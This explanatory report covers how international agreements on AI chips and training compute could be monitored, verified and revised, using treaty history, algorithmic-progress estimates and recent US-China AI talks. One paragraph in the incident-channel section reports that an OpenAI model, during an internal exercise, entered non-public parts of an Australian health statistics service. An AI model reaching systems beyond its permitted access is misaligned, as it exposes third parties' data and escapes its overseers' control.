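# Monitoring and review of international agreements on AI chips and training compute after signing

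## What work remains after an agreement on AI chips or compute is signed?

When governments sign an agreement to limit, share or track the hardware behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they settle what they promise to do, but they still have to decide who will collect information, who will check it, and who may change the rules once they no longer fit. Governments already make deals about selling AI chips and controlling their export, but no agreement that limits the computing used to train AI is known to be in force between major powers. An account of how one would work therefore has to draw on researchers' proposals and on older treaties about other things, chiefly weapons.

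### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor designed for, or well suited to, training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a common example. During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal values by running very large amounts of data through it. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

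Because chips differ in speed, comparing stocks of them requires a common measure. The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, or about 989 trillion FLOP per second with numbers stored in 16 bits. It measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas the total work in a training run is measured in FLOP. At full rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a hundred days on about 11,700 H100s, or two hundred years on sixteen. Real clusters run below that speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time.

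Most proposals for international limits target AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, need huge amounts of compute, an amount that by the Board's figures has doubled about every six months for a decade. The chips sit in data centres that outsiders can find, and inspectors can count them and measure how many operations they can perform per second. A government can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and pass on. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also treats chips as the easiest input to control in a way that another state can check, because they are physical objects.

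Governments worry about what the finished model can do, and chips are only a proxy for that. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap on training compute set below current practice would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A fixed limit therefore restricts capability less over time. The Board adds that a developer under inspection at home can rent computing capacity in another country.

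### Three kinds of agreement

In a supply deal, one government lets another country obtain chips on conditions, such as limits on where the chips are kept and who may use them. The recipient owes duties to the supplier, which can stop deliveries if the recipient ignores the conditions. Under shared export controls, several supplying states agree to license or refuse the same goods, and each applies the policy through its own customs and licensing offices. The suppliers owe duties to each other, and the buyers affected are usually not parties to the agreement.

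A limit on training restricts what the parties themselves do. It typically uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a ban or a duty to notify. Each party accepts the same limit as its rival and has no shipment to withhold if the rival cheats.

Harack and colleagues rate the sharing of AI chips as verifiable today if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse, and they do not expect five years of work to remove that condition. They rate rules on the computations inside data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That forecast depends on equipment that nobody has yet installed at scale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a much wider range of expert opinion on verification hardware that rival states could rely on, from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

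### One duty, five tasks

Suppose two states sign a treaty whose only operative sentence requires each party to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. A good deal of work remains before this requirement can be carried out.

The first task is administration, which is mostly defining terms. If a company has twelve H100s in one room and twelve in the next, joined by fast cable, someone must decide whether it owns one cluster of 24 or two clusters that each fall below the agreement's threshold. A newer chip may be much faster than an H100 at 8-bit precision but only somewhat faster at 16-bit, so the administrators must publish a conversion table and add each new product to it. They must also set deadlines, receive the declarations and keep them confidential. Larger treaties give this work to a technical secretariat,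 a permanent staff that collects declarations and prepares decisions, while a small one can leave it to an office in each foreign ministry.

Reporting requires domestic law because the chips mostly belong to companies. Each state needs a law that obliges owners to report to a ministry, which then reports to the other party. The treaty has to specify what a declaration contains (location, owner, chip model, number) and whether a party must file again when chips move. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a related system for training runs, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company that rents out the chips confirms that notice before it gives access. False reports are then riskier because two organisations hold a record of the same run.

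Verification means checking whether a party's conduct and declarations match its obligations. This is manageable for a declared cluster, because an inspector can visit and count the chips. Finding an undeclared cluster is harder. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary eight-chip servers. National technical means, a state's own satellites and other intelligence methods, may detect a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but not two servers in a basement. To show that a declaration is complete, the parties would have to track chips from the factory onwards, and the Board warns that smugglers can divert them before installation.

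Implementation review is regular collective examination of how the parties carry out the agreement and whether its rules still serve their purpose. It can find problems even when every declaration is accurate. For example, once a single chip does the work of four H100s, five chips exceed a declaration threshold that used to take seventeen, and small laboratories that neither party had in mind have to start filing declarations. At a yearly meeting, the parties might notice this, or that one party files late or inspectors keep waiting for visas.

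Somebody must then have the power to act on what the meeting finds, by amending the treaty or settling disputes. If the number 16 is part of the treaty text, changing it may require ratification by both countries, which can take years. The drafters could instead put it in an annex that officials may revise. The treaty also needs a procedure for disputes. For example, one party may suspect that a building the other calls a weather-forecasting centre holds 500 undeclared AI chips. Under many arms treaties, such questions go to a consultative commission, a standing body of the parties' representatives that settles compliance and technical questions, usually in private. If the treaty has no such procedure, the suspicious party can complain through ordinary diplomacy, tolerate the doubt or leave the treaty.

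### When signing is nearly enough

Not every promise creates all this work. If a government promises to deliver 10,000 chips by a certain date with no conditions on their use, nothing remains to be done once the recipient has counted them. Some standing duties, such as a promise not to build a new data centre the size of a power station, also need little attention because a breach would be large, slow and easy to see. Standing duties demand more work when a party can break them in secret while the underlying technology changes. These include the duty to declare small clusters and most of what a limit on training would require.

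Light administration is cheap and exposes fewer secrets, and negotiators can finish sooner because they do not have to agree on inspection rules. States have tried this approach in two arms treaties.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* traces the conference that produced it to tension over China, Japan's growing naval power and fear of an international naval arms race. The treaty capped replacement tonnage in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. The full terms are in His Majesty's Stationery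 Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

The treaty's drafters carefully defined "standard displacement" as the displacement of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve feed water, and they fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. This gave the parties a common unit for measuring battleships, as the H100-equivalent does for chips. The drafters also listed by name the seventy capital ships that the parties could keep. Surplus ships had to be made unfit for fighting within six months of the treaty's entry into force and scrapped within eighteen. Scrapping was a one-time act that other navies could observe.

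The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required little follow-up. A party replacing a capital ship or aircraft carrier had to tell the others the new ship's dimensions and the dates when it was authorised, laid down and completed. The treaty provided for no inspectors, secretariat or standing commission. The United States was to arrange one conference on technical developments after eight years, and a party could call another if a change of circumstances affected its security.

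The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but its larger omission was that it set no such limit for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It capped them only at 10,000 tons per ship and 8 inches per gun, so navies could go on competing in those classes without breaking the rules. The French government wanted to keep it that way, and declared when it deposited its ratification that the agreed ratios could not extend to other types of ship.

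The limits on capital ships lasted long enough for the powers to extend them. Under the London treaty of 1930, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, except to replace ships lost by accident. The Washington terms allowed any party to end the treaty for everyone on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. Finke adds that several parties had by then broken the treaty in spirit or outright, but names no ships or navies, so it is hard to judge how much a few inspectors would have caught. The preamble to the successor treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names only the United States, France and Britain. It lists exchanging information on naval construction among the treaty's aims, so the powers that stayed evidently still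 saw a use for reporting.

Inspectors probably would not have kept Japan in the naval treaty. A state that wants a larger fleet and has a lawful exit can leave a closely monitored treaty as easily as a loosely monitored one. The record supports only the narrower conclusion that five rivals restrained their largest and most visible weapons for about thirteen years with hardly any institutions to oversee the limits.

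The Moscow Treaty, which Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed on 24 May 2002, had even less in it. Its text has five short articles (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2002). It limited each side to no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012. A Bilateral Implementation Commission would meet at least twice a year, and either party could withdraw on three months' notice.

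The treaty contained no definition of a strategic warhead, no interim targets and no inspections of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the missing definition allowed the United States to count only "operationally deployed" warheads, which left out those in storage and those for submarines under overhaul. Counting every weapon that its planned forces could carry would have brought the American total to nearly 4,000.

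Bush defended the treaty's design in his letter to the Senate, part of the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002). He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy, that the two countries had no need to regulate each other's every step, and that the United States had been prepared to make its cuts alone. Russia was short of money to maintain its arsenal. Both governments were promising what they already meant to do, and they settled the text in about five months. By contrast, talks on the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which had long rules on counting and inspection, began in the early 1980s.

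By mid-2009 the United States was down to 2,126 deployed warheads, and official reports showed both countries on course to finish their reductions early. The commission rarely met, partly because, according to the Congressional Research Service, there were so few rules that questions of compliance were unlikely to arise. The small number of meetings is therefore weak evidence of good compliance. A Russian general had hoped to use the commission to discuss the stored warheads, but those discussions never took place.

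The treaty also needed more administration than it appeared to, because the parties relied on START's inspections and data exchanges. START expired on 5 December 2009, three years before the Moscow limits applied. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the Moscow commission had no power to decide on verification measures. When senators raised the coming gap, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld assured them that there was plenty of time to deal with it, but the two governments did not close it in time. A year after START expired, the Arms Control Association's *The Case for the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* described a "strategic blackout".

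New START, a fuller treaty, brought inspections back. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. The Moscow Treaty lapsed on the day New START took effect, almost two years before its only deadline, which was for meeting its one numerical limit.

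### Whether chips resemble ships or warheads

Very large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and visible during construction, and few organisations can build them. But data centres can be built much faster. The Washington replacement tables allow three years between laying a keel and completing the ship, and most capital ships had to serve for twenty years before a replacement could enter service. Finke cites a frontier data centre finished in about four months. The naval powers could wait eight years for a conference on new technology, but at the doubling rate the Scientific Advisory Board gives, training compute grows about 65,000-fold in that time.

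Satellites cannot count small numbers of chips, just as they cannot count warheads. START's negotiators dealt with this by counting missiles and bombers and multiplying by an agreed number of warheads for each type. The method worked because a warhead has little military use without a launcher, and launchers are large, whereas a chip needs only a server, electricity and cooling. Parties could count servers in known data centres and multiply, but they would miss chips elsewhere, and chips still in a warehouse would raise the question that the Moscow commission never took up.

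Unlike a warship or a warhead, which has one purpose, the same AI chips can train a new model, run an old one or do scientific work. Anyone checking compliance with a limit on training has to tell these uses apart. The Board describes power meters that owners could fit to existing machines. These meters report energy use and reveal tampering, but they cannot show what the chips are computing.

Agreements on AI chips or compute also lack the conditions that made the Moscow Treaty easy. Its parties wanted smaller arsenals and could rely on a working inspection system. According to the Board, major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority. They also have no existing compute inspections to rely on. A deal to supply chips can come closer to being that easy, at least for the delivery itself, but any condition on how the recipient uses the chips could again be breached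 in secret.

For limits on training, the work of monitoring depends largely on how high the parties set the size threshold. A rule that covered only gigawatt data centres would apply to a few conspicuous sites, as the rules on capital ships did, and notices and satellites might be enough to monitor it. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, a high threshold would miss the activity it was meant to catch, and the parties would have to lower it towards the size of clusters that nobody can see from outside.

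## How fast do limits on chips and training compute go out of date?

As Finke pointed out, better data and algorithms keep improving models even under a fixed compute cap. How often the parties must revise the cap depends on how fast models improve this way. If a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a legal run two years after signing may produce a model that would have required 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed.

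Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data probably explain much of it. They usually express it as a factor, here called g, by which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. If g is 3, a capability level that took nine units of compute to reach two years ago takes one today. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

### What the estimates measure

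Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6. The team, from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

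The estimate of k is the weak point because it is based on twelve models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a saving of 20x a year, while the two older families imply 4x and 5x. The plausible range across the three families is 1x to 50x, and at 1x a threshold would not go out of date.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. Scher used a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute, and fitted a line through them. The median line showed the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year from 2023 to 2025. An average weighted by his own judgement of the data gave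 a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

Individual lines in that analysis range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, and some are based on two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that the result depended on two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got estimates of 16x and 44x a year, and the commenter withdrew that point. The commenter still thought the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's best guess is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

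The familiar figure of 3x comes from a 2024 paper led by Ho, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's results imply that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

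Not all newer estimates are higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry cut compute needs 7.5-fold between their earliest and latest periods. That is about 3.4x a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. Both figures exclude individual companies' private techniques, which they estimate separately.

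Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Its author says the guess might change from day to day. None of the estimates fully captures progress in the later stages of training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use there.

### Which rate applies to a cap

Scher measured catch-up progress, or how quickly others can reproduce a known capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which used about 3% of the larger model's training compute and kept 97% of its capabilities. Scher included distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate.

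Which of the two rates to use for a treaty depends on where the parties set the cap. If they set it above every existing model, developers have no larger model to copy from, and the frontier rate is the better guide. If they set it below the frontier, developers can use existing larger models, some with openly released weights, to improve legal ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets its cap below the frontier. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, when DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times that. The draft's argument is based on a rate of 3x a year, but by Scher's later estimate the threshold would loosen much faster.

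A cap on training compute may also slow the efficiency gains that make it out of date, because some improvements help mainly in large runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer barred from scaling up cannot get the larger gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. It adds that researchers under a long-lasting limit might learn to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

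Evidence on small models favours that last possibility. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but they find large savings in compute below it. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on one broad test fell 50-fold within their data, which run from late 2022 to early 2025. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The need for scale therefore gives a low cap less protection against going out of date than a high one.

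How fast a compute limit goes out of date also varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined what score models could attain with a given pre-training budget and whether that score changed for later models. The attainable score stayed stable on four of six tasks but kept rising in mathematics. A compute cap might keep limiting some abilities but not others, so reviewers would need to test the abilities that originally worried the parties.

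### How far a cap drifts between reviews

Say that a cap has drifted by a factor D when a run exactly at the limit achieves what would have taken D times the limit at signing. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the time this takes in years is:

t = ln(D) / ln(g)

For a tenfold drift at g = 3, that is 2.303 divided by 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

| Yearly factor g | Origin of the figure | Time to tenfold drift | Drift in six months | Drift in one year | Drift in five years |
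|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 paper | 25 months | 1.7x | 3x | 243x |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 2.4x | 6x | 7,776x |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 4x | 16x | about 1 million |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 7.7x | 60x | about 780 million |

The five-year figures for the higher rates are arithmetic, not forecasts, because a pace measured over two years may not last for five. But even at the lowest rate, a review every five years would be too infrequent. After five years at that rate, a developer would need only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to match a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. That is below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a party to MIRI's draft must report a run. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. The same cluster would finish the smaller run in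 about three days.

Under the two lower estimates, yearly review limits the drift to a factor of three or six, and drafters could allow for that by setting the threshold lower by the same factor at the start. The margin also has to cover the time it takes to bring a decision into force. With yearly meetings, a six-month delay and g = 6, the margin is 6^1.5, or about 15. At g = 60, the drift is nearly eightfold even with half-yearly reviews and no delay, and the parties would be revising the number almost continuously.

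Revising the limits very often makes little sense if progress is slow, because compute is only a rough measure of performance. Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for release date, some models turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as others from the same company. If progress is threefold a year (g = 3), a half-yearly correction would be 1.7x, which is small compared with that spread.

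Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's 2024 paper attributes a 7.2-fold saving in compute to the transformer alone, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress at 3x a year. A yearly meeting could come eleven months after a jump of that size. For such cases, MIRI's draft lets an official change thresholds in an emergency, subject to later approval.

### Restricting research as well

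Lowering the threshold works only for a while. If the parties reduce the size of the largest unmonitored cluster in step with progress, the limit falls from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years at g = 3, or a year and a half at g = 6. After that, they would have to monitor single chips and then ordinary computers. Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that limiting compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

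Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Barnett, also at MIRI, argues that governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. A research ban lowers g. If it cut g from 6 to 1.5, a tenfold drift would take 5.7 years instead of 15 months, and a review every two years might be enough.

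Nobody knows whether a research ban could achieve that. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. But a training method can fit in a short document, and anyone could still apply published ideas they had not yet used. Much of the measured progress may also come from cleaning and selecting data, which is harder to separate from ordinary commercial work. Barnett notes that rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. The ban would also need revising, because officials would have to keep deciding which topics it covers.

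### Other ways a limit ages

As chips improve, a limit on cluster size stays just as strict but applies to more owners, including small laboratories. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because few individuals own that much hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5x a year in the long run. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $66,000 five years later, which many small firms could afford. Cheaper chips are therefore a reason to raise the limit, which conflicts with the case for lowering it as algorithms improve. A review body would have to weigh the added risk of a higher limit against the number of new owners it would otherwise have to supervise.

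Chip designers can also improve features that the unit ignores. MIRI's draft counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and treats machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. These conditions address training spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do a large run together, and that a government breaking a treaty would have reason to train this way. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these adds another number that may go out of date.

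Developers now do much of their work after pre-training, often through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A threshold that counts only pre-training misses this compute. Epoch AI's table of estimates lists an efficiency gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests for early reasoning models, which were trained this way. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. This lower limit is meant to stop developers from substantially improving old models that already exceed the main threshold.

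A training cap does not cover the compute used to run a model after training, and reasoning models can give better answers when they work longer on a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that training with ten to a hundred times more compute can cut the compute needed for each use by a factor of about ten. If the tradeoff also works in reverse, a developer at the cap could match the results of a much larger training run by using ten times as much compute on each answer. Barnett points out that running models at a dangerous scale might still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. In that case the parties could keep their training threshold but would have to start monitoring what the clusters run.

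### How the EU and California provide for revision

Two laws already contain compute thresholds and a way to change them. Both impose safety and transparency duties on developers without banning training. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra obligations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also apply the extra obligations to an individual model below the threshold, so it doesn't have to change the threshold to deal with one unusually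 efficient model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Neither procedure has much of a track record. The Commission had not changed the EU figure by July 2025, when it repeated the figure in its guidelines for model providers. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027.

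These thresholds also go out of date as training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year and that the biggest have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, a threshold that covered only the largest runs when it was set will, after about 17 months, also cover runs a tenth the size of the largest. A regulator who wants to supervise only the frontier should then raise the threshold, while one who worries about a fixed level of danger should lower it. Parties to a treaty that bans large runs have an easier choice, because legal runs cannot exceed the cap and the parties need only consider whether to lower it.

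### Predictability and the reopened bargain

Frequent revisions make it harder for companies to plan data centres, which they do years ahead. A training run that is legal when a company orders the chips might be illegal by the time they arrive. American chip exporters have already had to work with rules that changed repeatedly. California's law partly addresses this problem by requiring reviewers to consider whether developers can know before training that a rule will apply to them. Each revision also gives governments a chance to bargain again. A state that accepted 10^24 FLOP may refuse 10^23 unless it gets something in return, and because nearly all revisions would lower the limit, the states with the most chips would give something up each time.

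The treaty could include a formula for changing the limit. For example, the limit could fall by a factor of three every year unless the parties agree otherwise. Companies would then know the limit for years ahead, and a party that wanted to stop the reduction would have to persuade the others. However, the right factor is hard to choose. If the formula assumes 3 and the true figure is 6, the limit is four times too loose after two years and 32 times too loose after five. If the formula assumes 6 and the true figure is 3, the limit becomes too strict at the same rate.

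Current measurements of progress are too uncertain to trigger legal changes to the threshold on their own. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. A fixed schedule of threshold changes that officials check every year against new evidence looks more practical, because the threshold would still change when a meeting produced no agreement.

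Another option is to put the numbers in an annex that can be changed without renegotiating the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets its parties adjust reduction schedules. Scher and colleagues expect many of their figures to end up outside the main text. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

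A compute threshold, however, matters more than an inspection procedure because it determines what the treaty forbids. A legislature that approved a ban at 10^24 FLOP could reasonably regard a cut to 10^22 as a new treaty. Drafters could address that concern by stating in the main text how far officials may move the threshold in one year and how low it may go, so that legislatures approve the whole range when they ratify. Officials allowed to cut the threshold to a hundredth of its original value could keep pace for about four years at g = 3, or about thirteen months at g = 60, before the parties had to negotiate again.

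## What follow-up do existing chip deals and US–China AI talks provide for?

The main arrangements that governments had announced by late November 2026 contain no compute threshold to revise. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents. The United States had also let companies in the Gulf buy chips under certain conditions.

### Geneva and Beijing

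The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at a summit in California the previous November. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology sector. They issued no joint statement, and the governments announced no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

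In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety and that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

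The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It reports that China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. It also announces two standing bodies, one for trade in non-sensitive goods and one for investment. Advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls appear to fall outside their work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

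Yet both governments acted as though they had reached some agreement on AI. In July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He gave no terms. Outsiders can count the Boeing orders, but they had nothing against which to check either government's conduct on AI.

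### The September dialogue and incident channel

Bessent made a more definite offer on 20 September 2026, when he met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent called this a communication channel and played down any resemblance to a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not open to discussion, although Beijing had long wanted to revisit them.

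Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet on the visit, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November 2026. The two countries also agreed on a channel for SI incidents, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results but used the older term, artificial intelligence. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

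The two men in charge, Bessent and He, are trade negotiators. China's Ministry of Commerce said they would set up the dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, and that they had already held a first session during the September talks (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). That earlier session explains why both governments called the November meeting the "next" one, although some news reports described it as the first.

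Using the trade mechanism saved time, because the negotiators already knew each other and met often. It also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The September summit extended the tariff truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI warnings will also be arguing about tariffs.

Eight weeks after the summit, the governments had not said when the incident channel would start working. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements up to 17 November did not specify who would staff it, what would trigger a notice or what either government should do after receiving one. Neither government had published a form for the notice.

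OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health insurance statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same accident happened to a Chinese health database, the American government would first have to learn of it from the company, then decide whether an intrusion without known harm was serious enough to report to China. The Chinese official who received the warning would need to know whether the model was still active and whether the United States was asking for help. Unless the two governments had agreed how to handle these questions, one might say nothing about an event that the other considered an attack.

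EconoTimes cites a similar argument by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thinks that without shared criteria for notification, a government could misread a technical event as hostile action.

A channel can still be useful before governments have agreed which events require its use. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they agreed only that it was for emergencies. Officials who want to prevent a misunderstanding will probably use whatever channel exists. But a government that prefers to hide an accident can stay silent without breaking any published rule, and the other government has no agreed procedure for challenging it.

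CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, but Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

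### November: a speech, a summit and an unconfirmed session

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations shortly before the Shenzhen summit. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He had earlier suggested discussing autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

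This was an American agenda, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the work on testing or human authority. Bessent also described the warning channel as still being set up by the governments, so it was probably not yet operating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they would develop an action plan for their relationship and cooperate more on AI. The American government had not published its own account when that report appeared. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

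After his return, Trump announced a more ambitious plan, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further information on what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

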